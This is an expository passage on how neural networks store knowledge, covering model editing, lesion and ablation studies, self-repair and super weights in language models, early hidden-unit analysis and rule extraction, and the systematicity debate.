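Deliberately changing one fact tests discreteness more directly than ordinary training does, because an editor can choose the change that does the least harm. In the network that stores the rose, the steak and the lemon, the second smell unit has the weights (0, 2, 0, 0) after error correction. Suppose we want to reverse this unit's output for the steak but keep its outputs for the rose and the lemon.

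| Weights of the second smell unit | Rose | Steak | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing: (0, 2, 0, 0) | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| After one correction for the steak: (1, 1, 1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| After an edit that avoids the other two: (2, 2, 1, −1) | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A single ordinary correction subtracts twice the steak's sight from the weights, which damages the response to the lemon because the two sights overlap. In the last row, the change to the original weights is instead (2, 0, 1, −1). This vector has a dot product of −2 with the steak's sight and zero with each of the others, so it changes the response to the steak and to nothing else on the list.

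The steak is functionally discrete by the test of adding and removing, but the edit does not show where the network had stored it. Before the edit, all three answers came from the unit's second weight. The edit keeps that weight the same and changes the three that had been zero. A successful edit shows that some change to the weights alters one answer without altering the others. In a linear unit, such a change exists whenever the item's input is not a weighted sum of the other inputs.

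If learning one item damages another, the two depend on something in common, even if it is only an output bias. But two items can share every weight without interfering, either because their inputs are perpendicular, as the rose's and the steak's are, or because the new item fits what the network already knows. Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington found in 1993 that interference disappears when a network first trains on a random sample from a highly regular domain. The usual explanation is that later items resemble those the network has learned, in which case sharing weights prevents the damage.

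The smell unit has four input weights, so one can set the outputs of at most four items independently. With four such items in place, the sight of any fifth object is a weighted sum of their sights, and editing any item in that sum changes the unit's output for the fifth object. The last edit in the table changes the unit's response to an object with the sight (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) from 1 to 2, but nobody would notice without testing that object.

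Methods for editing language models use much the same algebra. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats a weight matrix in an MLP layer as a linear associator. It finds the activation vector that the layer receives for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, then adds an outer product to the matrix so that this vector leads the model to answer "Rome" instead of "Paris". *AlphaEdit* (2025), by Junfeng Fang and colleagues, refines the approach by restricting each change to directions that barely affect the outputs for a large sample of other knowledge, as the last edit in the table does.

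The measured success rate of such edits depends heavily on the test. Wanli Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Many earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding words at each step of its answer, which hid its mistakes.

Egan's point about consequences raises the standard further. Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also expect to find it in Italy and would not look for it in Paris. If a model gives the new answer to the edited question but the old answers to questions about these consequences, the editor has changed one response without replacing the item of knowledge behind it. To demonstrate discreteness convincingly, an edit would have to change the fact and its consequences while leaving unrelated facts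 intact, including those the editor had not thought to protect.

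## What damage to a network shows about where knowledge is stored

Connectionists in the 1980s treated the effects of damaging a network as evidence about where it stores knowledge. Connectionist networks tend to get gradually worse overall as an experimenter removes more of their units or connections, whereas crossing out an entry in a telephone directory destroys only that number. Researchers call this gradual decline graceful degradation, and many inferred from it that a network's knowledge has no single location.

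Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, write that performance degrades gracefully because many units and connections share the knowledge and the processing. Even if that is true, the reverse inference, from graceful degradation to distributed storage, could still be unsound, since something else might also cause a gradual decline.

### Damaged reading networks

In 1986 Hinton and Sejnowski trained a network to produce the meanings of twenty three-letter words. The letters fed 20 intermediate units, which fed 30 units for features of meaning. Plaut and Shallice report that the intact network was almost perfect, and that it got only 1.4% of its responses wrong when Hinton and Sejnowski removed single intermediate units. If each of the 20 intermediate units had stored a different word, each removal would have made 5% of responses wrong. Of the wrong responses, 59% were the exact meaning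 of another word, and that word resembled the right one in spelling or meaning more often than chance would predict.

Hinton and Sejnowski also retrained the network after damaging it. It recovered quickly, and retraining it on most of the words improved its answers for the rest, even though they had paired spellings with meanings at random. Stone and Jupp (2007) prove in *Free-Lunch Learning* that this kind of recovery follows from storing associations in distributed form.

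Retraining a damaged network on one item can partly restore another if they share weights, as a single linear unit shows. Suppose the unit has learned to predict smell from the sight of a rose and a lemon, represented by vectors p and q of length one with a dot product of 0.5. Random noise then adds a vector v to its weights. Retraining on the rose alone removes the part of the noise that lies along p and leaves v − (v · p)p. A quarter (0.5²) of the lemon's squared length also lies along p, so the expected squared error for the lemon falls by a quarter, whatever its smell. Relearning the rose could not help with the lemon if the two used separate connections. But it would not help with a steak that shares the rose's weights either if their sight vectors are perpendicular. Recovery of untrained items is therefore good evidence of shared weights, but a lack of recovery is poor evidence against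 them.

In *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, Hinton and Shallice (1991) used a larger network to model deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people with brain damage may read "river" as "ocean". The network was trained on 40 words in five categories, and had 68 units for features of meaning and 60 "clean-up" units that exchanged signals with the meaning units. These signals made each word's meaning an attractor, a pattern the network settles into whenever it starts from a similar enough one. Damage almost anywhere in the network led it to confuse "cat" with words like "dog" (similar in meaning), "cot" (similar in spelling) and "rat" (similar in both), all more often than chance would predict.

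These networks had no place for each word, but their connections were not interchangeable, because the effects of damage depended on its location. Lesions near the letters produced more confusions of spelling, while lesions near the meaning units produced more confusions of meaning. *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* reports that the site of the lesion also considerably affected how much a damaged network relearned and how much this helped with untreated words.

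A damaged network that fails to answer may still retain information about the answer. When Hinton and Shallice removed every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network read only 40% of words correctly and gave no clear answer to the rest. In 91.7% of those failures, its pattern of meaning was still closer to the right category than to any other, compared with 20% by chance.

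After damage to the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, one network read 75% of food words correctly, but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. The same lesion had no such effect in a second network, which differed only in its random starting weights. An investigator with only one network, or one patient, could easily have mistaken this accident for evidence of a food module.

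### Opposite deficits in one network

A patient who can do one task but not another may simply have lost the ability to do the harder one. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which two patients have opposite deficits. In the classic case, described by Medler and colleagues (2005), Broca's patients understood speech fairly normally but could not speak, whereas Wernicke's patients could speak but understood little. Researchers have traditionally concluded that separate modules perform the two tasks. Davies points out in *Double Dissociation* that this is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on what the other explanations are.

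Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes one patient who read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones, and another who read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, addressed this pattern with a network from his earlier work with Shallice. The network read 20 concrete words, such as "tart", and 20 abstract words, such as "tact". The concrete words had more features of meaning. Plaut and Shallice had found that damaging different connections produced opposite deficits.

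| Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| 70% of those from clean-up units to meaning units | 12.2% | 21.6% |

Abstract words have few features, so they engage the clean-up units only weakly and depend on the direct route from letters to meaning. Concrete words get strong support from the clean-up units, which can correct errors caused by damage to the direct route. Severe damage to the clean-up connections removes that support. Every word uses both sets of connections, so the double dissociation is not evidence of separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

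The damage does reveal a division of labour, though. Bullinaria thinks the only disagreement left is whether to call the two damaged sites modules. Bechtel argues that networks can produce double dissociations precisely because their parts do different tasks. Plaut's result is therefore evidence against matching each part to a kind of word. It supports the weak thesis, that the network has interdependent parts with identifiable tasks.

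Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tried to remove even this division of labour. Their network had no intermediate or clean-up units, only letter units connected to meaning units and meaning units connected to each other. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between letter and meaning units usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage it harmed concrete words more in some copies. Damage to the connections among meaning units harmed concrete words almost exclusively.

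Malharin and colleagues count the mixed results as a double dissociation from a single set of connections. The standard is lenient, because it counts any copy that does worse on one class of word, and among a hundred random lesions some will fall on either side by luck. Bullinaria reports that he and Nick Chater got similar opposite deficits in small networks in 1995, and that these disappeared when they used more hidden units. What remained was a single dissociation, in which items that follow a rule survived more damage than exceptions. (If the exceptions are much more frequent in training, general damage of different severity can produce opposite deficits even in a large network.)

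### Copies and superposition under the same lesion

Besides superposition, the obvious explanation for graceful degradation is that the network keeps spare copies of what it has learned. To compare the two, suppose an output unit has 1,000 incoming weights and must answer +1 or −1 for each of ten objects. Only the sign of its output counts.

In the copying network, each object switches on 100 input units of its own. Each unit's weight is +0.01 or −0.01, depending on the answer, so the network stores 100 identical copies of the answer for each object. In the superposing network, each object is a random pattern of +1 and −1 over all 1,000 input units, and the weights are the sum of ten tables, each divided by 1,000, as in a linear associator. The results table shows the average output in the direction of the right answer and how much it typically varies.

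| Weights removed | Copying network | Superposing network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 ± 0.09 |
| 500 at random | 0.5 ± 0.05 | 0.5 ± 0.07 |
| 900 at random | 0.1 ± 0.03 | 0.1 ± 0.03 |
| The 100 used by one object | 0 for that object, 1 for the others | No such set; removing any 100 gives 0.9 ± 0.09 for every object |

Both networks still answer almost perfectly after losing a random half of their weights. After losing nine tenths, the superposing network gets about one answer in 2,300 wrong, and the copying network loses an object about once in 68,000 cases. In each network, the average output equals the fraction of weights that survive. The copying network stores each object in a definite location, but random damage doesn't reveal this difference between the networks; only removing exactly the right 100 weights does.

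In both networks, no weight contributes more than 0.01 to an output of about 1. Bullinaria identifies small contributions as the general condition for graceful degradation. He compared two trained networks, with 30 and 100 hidden units, on the same task. In the smaller one, many single contributions were larger than the output unit's total input because other contributions cancelled them, so losing one could change the answer completely. The larger network had very few such contributions. Bullinaria found that avoiding them can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. Graceful degradation is therefore a sign that a network has ample capacity and divides the work evenly, however it stores knowledge.

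### Self-repair in language models

In both of these networks, the surviving weights contribute what they did before the damage. Language models can also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect (2023)* describes experiments on factual recall that ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output for other prompts. Another layer then contributed more to the right answer. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so makes backups useful.

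Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads, the units into which an attention layer divides its work. A head's direct effect is the amount that its output adds straight to the score of the right token. Then

self-repair = direct effect − drop in the score after ablation.

If a head adds 2 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.5, other components have made up the remaining 1.5, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda ran a model with about a billion weights on a million tokens and, for each head, examined the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. They found imperfect self-repair for many heads in later layers, and the result held across model sizes and families.

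Simpler processes than a spare component taking over can also produce measured self-repair. For example, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before it scores the tokens. Suppose the final vector is (4, 3), where the first number lies along the direction for the right token and a single head supplies 3 of the 4. The vector has length 5, so after rescaling to length one the score is 0.8 and the head's direct effect is 0.6. Without the head, the vector is (1, 3), with length 3.16, and the score is 0.32. The score has fallen by 0.48 instead of 0.6, so the formula gives a self-repair of 0.12, a fifth of the head's effect, although no other component has changed its output.

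*The Hydra Effect* also reports that late MLP layers lower the score of the model's top-scoring token. Suppose such a layer always cancels 30% of the score that reaches it, so that a score of 10 becomes 7. If ablating an attention layer takes away 4, the remaining 6 becomes 4.2, and the final score falls by 2.8 instead of 4. The late layer holds no copy of the lost information. Like Watt's governor, it responds to a change in the quantity it regulates. Ablating only the late layer would raise the score from 7 to 10, whereas the score would stay at 7 if the layer were an idle backup.

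These cases complicate what the neuroscientist Martha Farah called the locality assumption, that damage to one component leaves the others working as before. The remaining components of an ablated model keep their weights and apply the same functions, but to changed inputs. Their outputs may therefore change too, so the drop in performance does not measure what the missing component contributed.

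Ablating several heads together is one way to detect backups. *Spontaneous Context Restoration (2026)*, a study of how language models recover from corrupted text, ablates four, six or all eight heads in one layer to test whether recovery depends on particular heads. It corrupts 10%, 30% or 50% of the input. An ablated head gives equal weight to the current position and every earlier one, so it can no longer select relevant words, but it still passes on an average of the context. If the model still recovers, the selection might be unnecessary or there might be backups in other layers, but recovery could still depend on the average.

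### Weights that a model cannot lose

Removing a single weight makes some language models fail. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Mengxia Yu and colleagues set one of the roughly seven billion weights in Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from about 70% to 35%, and it could no longer produce sensible text. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, left accuracy at about 69%. Yu and colleagues call such indispensable weights super weights.

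The super weight cannot hold most of what the model knows, even though removing it does so much damage. A 16-bit weight can distinguish only 65,536 values, far too few to encode the answers to thousands of unrelated questions. The weight lies in an early MLP layer and helps to create an enormous activation that persists through the later layers. Without it, the model gives too much probability to common words such as "the". Restoring the activation by hand brought accuracy back only to about 50%, so the weight must have other effects too. It seems to maintain a condition that the rest of the model needs, as a power supply does for a computer.

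Super weights also show that a large trained network doesn't always degrade gracefully when damaged. Llama-7B still works after losing thousands of other large weights but fails when a single super weight is removed, so an average over random lesions would almost certainly miss its most vulnerable point.

### Inferring organization from ablations

If a network still performs well after a component is removed, this shows only that the rest of the network is sufficient for the inputs tested. The component may be idle, have a copy elsewhere, or hold a small share of many superposed items. Removing two components, separately and together, narrows the possibilities. Suppose the network scores 1 when intact and 0 when both components are removed.

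| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Joint loss minus the separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B takes over if A fails, and A if B fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B each add half of the score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B needs the output of A | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

This test depends on the exact score, not just on whether the answer is right. If any score above 0.3 yields the right answer, two components that each contribute half the score will look like backups for each other, because the network fails only when both are removed. Even with exact scores, a zero in the last column does not distinguish copies from superposition, because the contributions of the copies in the ten-object network also add up. Retraining the network on some items and testing it on the others is more informative in that case, because improvement on unrelated items would suggest that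 the items share weights.

A compensated ablation shows that the component was contributing and that other parts respond to its absence. This could be redundancy or integration, as with the late layer that cancels part of the score. Ablating pairs of components may not be enough to tell which, because a third component can back up the other two. The number of possible combinations doubles with each additional component, which is why some recent methods for decomposing weights ablate their components in many combinations during training.

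When ablating a component destroys an ability, the network as it stands needs that component for the ability. The component may perform one step of the task, or it may keep all the other components within their working range. Testing unrelated abilities helps distinguish these possibilities. If only recall of capital cities fails, the component probably has a specific job in that task. If the model can no longer write a sentence, its failure on capital cities is almost no evidence of where it stored them.

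## How researchers analysed hidden units and extracted rules before 2000

Ablation can show that a network needs a component, but it rarely shows what the component does. To find that out, researchers have to look at how the component responds to different inputs. By 1989 several researchers, including Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky, had methods for analysing trained networks, and some had found parts with recognisable tasks. Still, connectionists were not always optimistic about this kind of work. Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* quotes Mozer and Smolensky's remark that year that "all you can see is a big pile of goo" if you open up a network or a brain.

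### A network for family relationships

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to output everyone who fit. It had an input unit for each of the 24 people and each of the 12 relationships. The person units fed one group of 6 hidden units, and the relationship units fed another group of 6. Both groups fed a layer of 12 units, which fed a layer of 6, which fed 24 output units, one for each person.

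The trees contain 104 such facts. Hinton trained the network twice on 100 of them, starting from different random weights each time. It learned all 100, then got all four of the remaining facts right in one run and three in the other.

Because each person has a single input unit, a hidden unit's 24 incoming weights show how it responds to each person. One of the six units for people distinguished the English from the Italians. Most of the others did not encode nationality, so they responded similarly to each English person and the Italian in the same position in the family tree. Another unit encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. No unit encoded the person's sex. This surprised Hinton at first, but a word like "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer, and one of the relationship units encoded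 it.

The input does not indicate anyone's generation. The network learned to represent generation because it helps to express many facts at once. For example, if the first person is old and the relationship is "husband", the answer must be old too. Hinton called such steps micro-inferences. The network therefore had units for properties of people but none for individual facts.

To make the weights easier to read, Hinton shrank each of them by 0.2% after every update, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. The shrinking also sometimes splits one unit's job between two, because two units with weights of w/2 can do the job of one unit with a weight of w, and their squared weights add up to only w²/2 rather than w².

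### Clusters in NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, analysed a larger network, NETtalk. Its input is a window of seven letters, with 29 units for each position. It has 80 hidden units. Its 26 output units describe the sound of the middle letter by features such as voicing and vowel height, and also mark stress. The version they analysed got 95% of the sounds right in 1,000 common words.

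The network could not have memorised English word by word. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that its performance hardly changed when they altered the weights at random by an average of 0.25, so about four bits are enough to specify each weight. The 18,629 weights therefore hold about 80,000 bits, whereas the dictionary of 20,012 words would take nearly two million bits to store. The network must therefore have used regularities in spelling, but this did not show how it encoded them.

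About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore compared whole patterns of hidden activity. They averaged the hidden activation vectors for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". A clustering program joined the closest averages into groups, then joined the closest groups, until all 79 averages belonged to one tree.

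The tree separated vowels completely from consonants. Among the vowels, pairings with the same letter were closest together, while the consonants were grouped more by how similar they sounded. Two more networks, trained from different starting weights, ended up with completely different weights but produced nearly the same tree.

Part of this result is unsurprising, because the output features for vowels differ from those for consonants, and backpropagation tends to give similar hidden patterns to inputs that need similar outputs. The grouping of vowels by letter is more informative because the output features do not explain it. But a clustering program produces a tree from any set of vectors. It uses only the distances between them, so rotating all the vectors together would leave the tree unchanged. The method therefore works even when single units have no clear meaning, but it cannot identify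 the units, directions or weights responsible for a cluster.

### Principal components of a sentence network

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, looked for directions in the space of hidden-unit activations. The network received sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word. After each word, it copied the activations of its 70 hidden units into a set of context units, which fed back into the hidden units along with the next word. The vocabulary had 23 items, each with its own input unit, so the input did not show which words were nouns or which were plural.

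The sentences contained relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict "feed" rather than "feeds", the network must keep track of the plural "boys" while it processes "Mary chases". The network failed to learn when Elman trained it on the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones.

Elman then applied principal component analysis to the hidden activation vectors. This finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on, up to 70 directions. Plotting a sentence's position along a few of these directions, word by word, showed what the directions corresponded to.

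| Principal components | What they tracked |
|---|---|
| 2 | Whether the main subject was singular or plural |
| 1 and 3 | Whether a noun was subject or object, and whether a verb needed an object |
| 4 | Whether a word was a noun or a verb |
| 1 and 11 | How deeply a clause was embedded, and which noun it described |

The second component behaved much like a memory of whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which was in the training data. The two paths stayed apart throughout the relative clause and came together at the main verb, when the network no longer needed the information. Each embedded clause repeated the path of the main clause, slightly shifted. The shifts were clear for about three levels of embedding and then became unreliable.

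This is much closer to identifying a part than clustering is, but the evidence is correlational. Elman did not change the score along the second component to see whether the network would then predict the wrong verb form. The eleventh component also shows the risk of judging directions by how much activity varies along them, because an analyst who kept only the few components that accounted for the most variation would have missed it.

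### Bands of activation in a logic network

In 1995, Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues returned to analysing single units, using a network that had learned to identify the type and validity of 576 simple arguments. The network had 14 input, 10 hidden and 3 output units. Its units were an unusual kind called value units, which respond strongly only when their total input falls within a narrow range.

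After training, the researchers plotted each hidden unit's activation for all 576 arguments. The points often fell into separate bands. The researchers then looked in each band for "definite features", which are inputs that have the same value throughout the band, or pairs of inputs that are always equal or always opposite.

Hidden unit 8 had three bands of 192 arguments each. Its average activation was 0.03 for arguments containing "or", 0.11 for "if … then" and 0.82 for "not both … and". Other units were harder to label. Unit 3 was almost inactive for 456 arguments that had no definite features in common, and its other two bands depended on combinations of conditions.

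All valid arguments of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same combination of bands across the ten units. The definite features of those bands nearly matched the textbook rule, lacking only the condition that B and the conclusion must be both negated or both unnegated. Berkeley's explanation is that the network could classify the limited training set without this condition. If so, the network should wrongly accept "If A then B; A; therefore not B". Testing that prediction would help show whether the description does more than summarise the training data.

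The bands are weaker evidence about what the network uses. A definite feature describes the inputs that fall into a band, but the difference between two bands may not affect the next layer, especially when the bands are as close as 0.03 and 0.11. Berkeley suggested that the results blur the distinction between connectionist and symbolic systems. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* calls this kind of conclusion premature, because a unit whose bands are easy to label may still be one element of a coarse code.

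### Contributions and relevance

A highly active hidden unit has no effect on an output if the weight between them is zero. In 1989 Sanger therefore analysed contributions, which are hidden activations multiplied by the weights to an output unit. He applied principal component analysis to the contributions in a small version of NETtalk and found which groups of hidden units were responsible for which outputs. Each hidden unit had fewer responsibilities when the network had more hidden units.

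Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, repeatedly removed the least important units, partly so that the remaining network would be simple enough to describe by a few rules. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, define their measure of a unit's relevance as

relevance = error without the unit − error with the unit.

Testing every unit separately is slow, so Mozer and Smolensky multiplied each unit's activation by a number α, normally 1, and calculated how quickly the error would rise as α began to fall. They used the absolute error because the squared error can make an essential unit seem irrelevant. If the target is 1 and a single hidden unit supplies all of it, the squared error is (1 − α)², which is almost flat near α = 1. The absolute error, 1 − α, rises steadily as α falls and gives the correct relevance of 1.

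### Turning a network into rules

Researchers extract rules from a network to replace it with statements that people can read and check. In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published a method for extracting M-of-N rules, in which a unit turns on when at least M of N conditions hold. The method groups a unit's incoming weights by size, replaces each weight with its group's average, and discards groups that can never affect the result.

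Suppose a unit has inputs A to E, each either 0 or 1, with weights 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 0.6 and 0.4, and turns on when its weighted sum exceeds 7. The first three weights average 4 and the last two average 0.5. Using these averages, any two of A, B and C give 8, which exceeds 7. One of them with both D and E gives only 5, so D and E never affect whether the unit turns on. The rule is "at least 2 of A, B and C", and it gives the same output as the original unit for all 32 possible inputs.

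If the weights are instead 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the threshold is 7.5, the weights do not form natural groups. Averaging them all to 3 gives the rule "at least 3 of 5". This rule wrongly turns the unit on when the active inputs have weights 3, 2 and 1, which sum to 6, or 4, 2 and 1, which sum to 7. It wrongly turns the unit off when they have weights 5 and 4, which sum to 9, or 5 and 3, which sum to 8. The rule agrees with the unit on 28 of the 32 possible inputs, a fidelity of 87.5%.

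Towell and Shavlik extracted rules that were about as accurate as the networks they came from, in tests that included recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. But they had built the networks from experts' approximate rules, with a unit for each concept in the rules, so the units already had names before training, which only refined the networks. In a network that starts from random weights, someone would still have to work out what each hidden unit meant before a rule about it could be informative.

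Mark Craven and Shavlik avoided this problem in 1996 with TREPAN, which ignores the hidden units. It builds a decision tree by using the network to classify the training examples and as many artificial examples as it needs. On the promoter task, the networks classified about 91% of new examples correctly, compared with about 88% for TREPAN's trees and about 84% for C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data. TREPAN's trees gave the same classification as the networks for about 86% of examples on this task and about 96% on a task based on voting records in the US Congress.

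The promoter figures show why accuracy and fidelity are different. Because there are only two possible answers, the figures imply that the trees correctly classified more than half of the examples the networks got wrong. A faithful copy would have repeated those mistakes. Even perfect fidelity would not be evidence about a network's parts, because the same tree would fit any two networks that always give the same answers.

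### Finite automata from recurrent networks

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a table showing which state follows each input. In the early 1990s Lee Giles and colleagues extracted automata from recurrent networks that had learned to classify strings of symbols. They divided each hidden unit's range into equal intervals, which split the space of activation vectors into boxes. They treated each box the network visited as a state, recorded which box followed each symbol, and merged states when the difference between them did not affect the network's answers.

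For instance, suppose a network with one recurrent unit has to report whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and the unit's activation stays near 0.1 after an even number of 1s and near 0.9 after an odd number. Two boxes are enough to recover the correct automaton, in which each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

Elman describes a related result by Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, who trained a recurrent network to predict strings generated by an automaton. The network's hidden vectors corresponded to the automaton's states, but vectors for the same state also differed according to the path the string had taken to reach it, even though the task did not require this. An automaton extracted from the network would leave out those differences.

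The method becomes unreliable when a network uses a continuous quantity. Suppose a unit counts symbols by starting at 1 and halving its activation with each one. Boxes of width 0.1 yield five states, width 0.01 yields eight, and width 0.001 yields eleven, so the number of states depends on the analyst's choice of box width. John Kolen argued more generally in 1994 that changing how one divides the space can change even the kind of machine one extracts. Elman's network, which encoded the depth of a clause by shifting its path, is a realistic example of the problem.

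### Whether a simulation explains anything

Michael McCloskey, who had helped discover catastrophic interference, argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that connectionist networks are neither theories of cognition nor simulations of theories, though they may help researchers develop theories. A network may read words as people do without anyone knowing how. Forster similarly argued in *Computational modeling and elementary process analysis in visual word recognition* that showing a network can perform a task is not enough without a detailed theory of how it performs the task.

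Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, illustrates the complaint with a historian who trains a network to predict the outcomes of political uprisings. The network gives the right answer for the French Revolution and many other cases, but its hidden units correspond to nothing in history or politics, so the historian still has no theory of revolution.

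The obvious reply is to analyse the network. Elman argues that people who say a network has learned "implicit" rules are often describing their own failure to understand it. In LibreTexts' *Architectural Connectionism*, Dawson says that analyses like those of the logic network reveal the steps by which a network solves its problem. If the historian found a direction in the hidden units' activity that tracked the price of bread, historians would have a hypothesis about revolutions that they could test elsewhere.

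This reply answers only part of the complaint. Knowing how a network reads does not show that people read the same way. McCloskey compared networks to laboratory animals, which researchers can study more freely than people. Green objected that rats and people share a physiology and an evolutionary history, but nothing guarantees that a network resembles people in any relevant way. Dawson accepted that psychologists must test anything they discover in a network against evidence about people or animals, such as their errors.

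Mark Seidenberg gave a different reply in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993), arguing that a few general connectionist principles that apply across many domains can help explain behaviour. He may be right about psychology, but general principles of learning do not identify the parts of a particular network. Green also goes too far when he calls the hidden units of connectionist networks "strictly speaking, uninterpretable". Hinton's unit for generation and the logic network's unit 8 are counterexamples.

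### Units, perpendicular axes and small networks

Hinton and Berkeley could interpret individual units because the properties they were looking for happened to correspond to single units. Most of NETtalk's units did not correspond to a single property. Principal component analysis doesn't require this correspondence, but it finds only perpendicular directions, and the directions that represent features need not be perpendicular.

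Suppose a layer represents two features along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.6, and each feature is present half the time, independently of the other. The first principal component lies halfway between the two directions, and the second is perpendicular to it. Both features score 0.89 on the first component, and they score 0.45 and −0.45 on the second, so neither component corresponds to a single feature.

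Feature superposition makes this worse. In the pentagon network, five features share two hidden units, but principal component analysis can find at most two directions. If the five features are equally common and independent, activity varies equally in every direction, so its choice of directions is also arbitrary. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit because they can find more directions than the layer has dimensions.

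The early methods also depended on small networks and simple inputs. Hinton inspected six units for people, and each input unit stood for one known person. Dawson recommends using the simplest network that can reliably learn a task, because a network with too many hidden units tends to develop idiosyncratic detectors that don't generalise well. Researchers studying a language model with thousands of hidden units per layer cannot follow this advice, because they have to analyse the network as trained.

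## Symbolic structure in distributed vectors

The analyses of early networks found properties such as a person's generation or whether a noun is singular or plural. Understanding a sentence also requires knowing who did what to whom. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words, so a vector that only records which people and relations are present would be the same for both. In the late 1980s, critics of connectionism argued that human thought requires representations built from reusable parts, or constituents. A constituent would be part of what a network represents at a given moment, rather than part of the machinery in its weights.

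### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, start from the observation that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts brings with it the ability to think certain others. No native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might, because a learner can memorise one entry and skip the next. (Vocabulary really is like a phrase book, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".) The argument then runs as follows:

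1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two mental representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that thinking is sensitive to the arrangement.
3. The mind therefore has representations with constituent structure, as symbolic theories hold.

An older argument for the same conclusion relied on productivity, the supposed ability to understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists could deny that people have this ability. The argument from systematicity needs only a few ordinary sentences, and Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals to be systematic too. It would be strange if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but could never learn the reverse.

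Hinton suggested representing a sentence with features that combine a person and a role, such as "John-agent" and "girl-patient". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that if these features are atomic, "John-agent" is no more closely related to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle". A network that can represent John acting on the girl might also have the features to represent the girl acting on John, but that would be a coincidence.

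McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) presents the challenge as a dilemma. A connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a symbolic system is not an alternative to symbolic theories.

Constituents alone do not guarantee systematicity. A programmer could write a symbolic parser that accepts "John" only as a subject, so the symbolic explanation must also assume that the rules treat all noun phrases alike. If connectionists may make a similar assumption, the symbolic account has less of an advantage than the argument suggests. The "John-agent" example still shows that a network needs some relation between its representations of the same person in different roles.

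### Constituents that are present and constituents that are recoverable

The second step of the argument leaves open what it takes for a representation to have parts. Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, distinguishes two ways of building a complex representation. In a concatenative scheme, every complex expression literally contains its constituents, as the formula "(P&Q)" contains "P". A functional scheme requires only general and reliable procedures for producing the whole from its constituents and recovering them from it.

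Van Gelder's example of a functional scheme is the logician Kurt Gödel's code for turning formulas into numbers. If the sign for "not" is numbered 3 and the letter P is numbered 5, the formula "not P" becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944. Anyone can recover both symbols by counting how many times 2 and 3 divide 1,944, even though its digits include neither 3 nor 5.

Jordan Pollack had built a network with the same property, which illustrates van Gelder's point that "representations of structure need not be structured representations". The network compressed a sequence of items into a single pattern over its hidden units and could recover the items in order, although no part of the pattern resembled any of them.

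This answers the claim that only symbolic systems can represent structure. It does not yet explain systematicity, which also requires processes that respond to the structure. Van Gelder saw no barrier in principle to building such processes but admitted that connectionists had barely begun.

### Binding by multiplication

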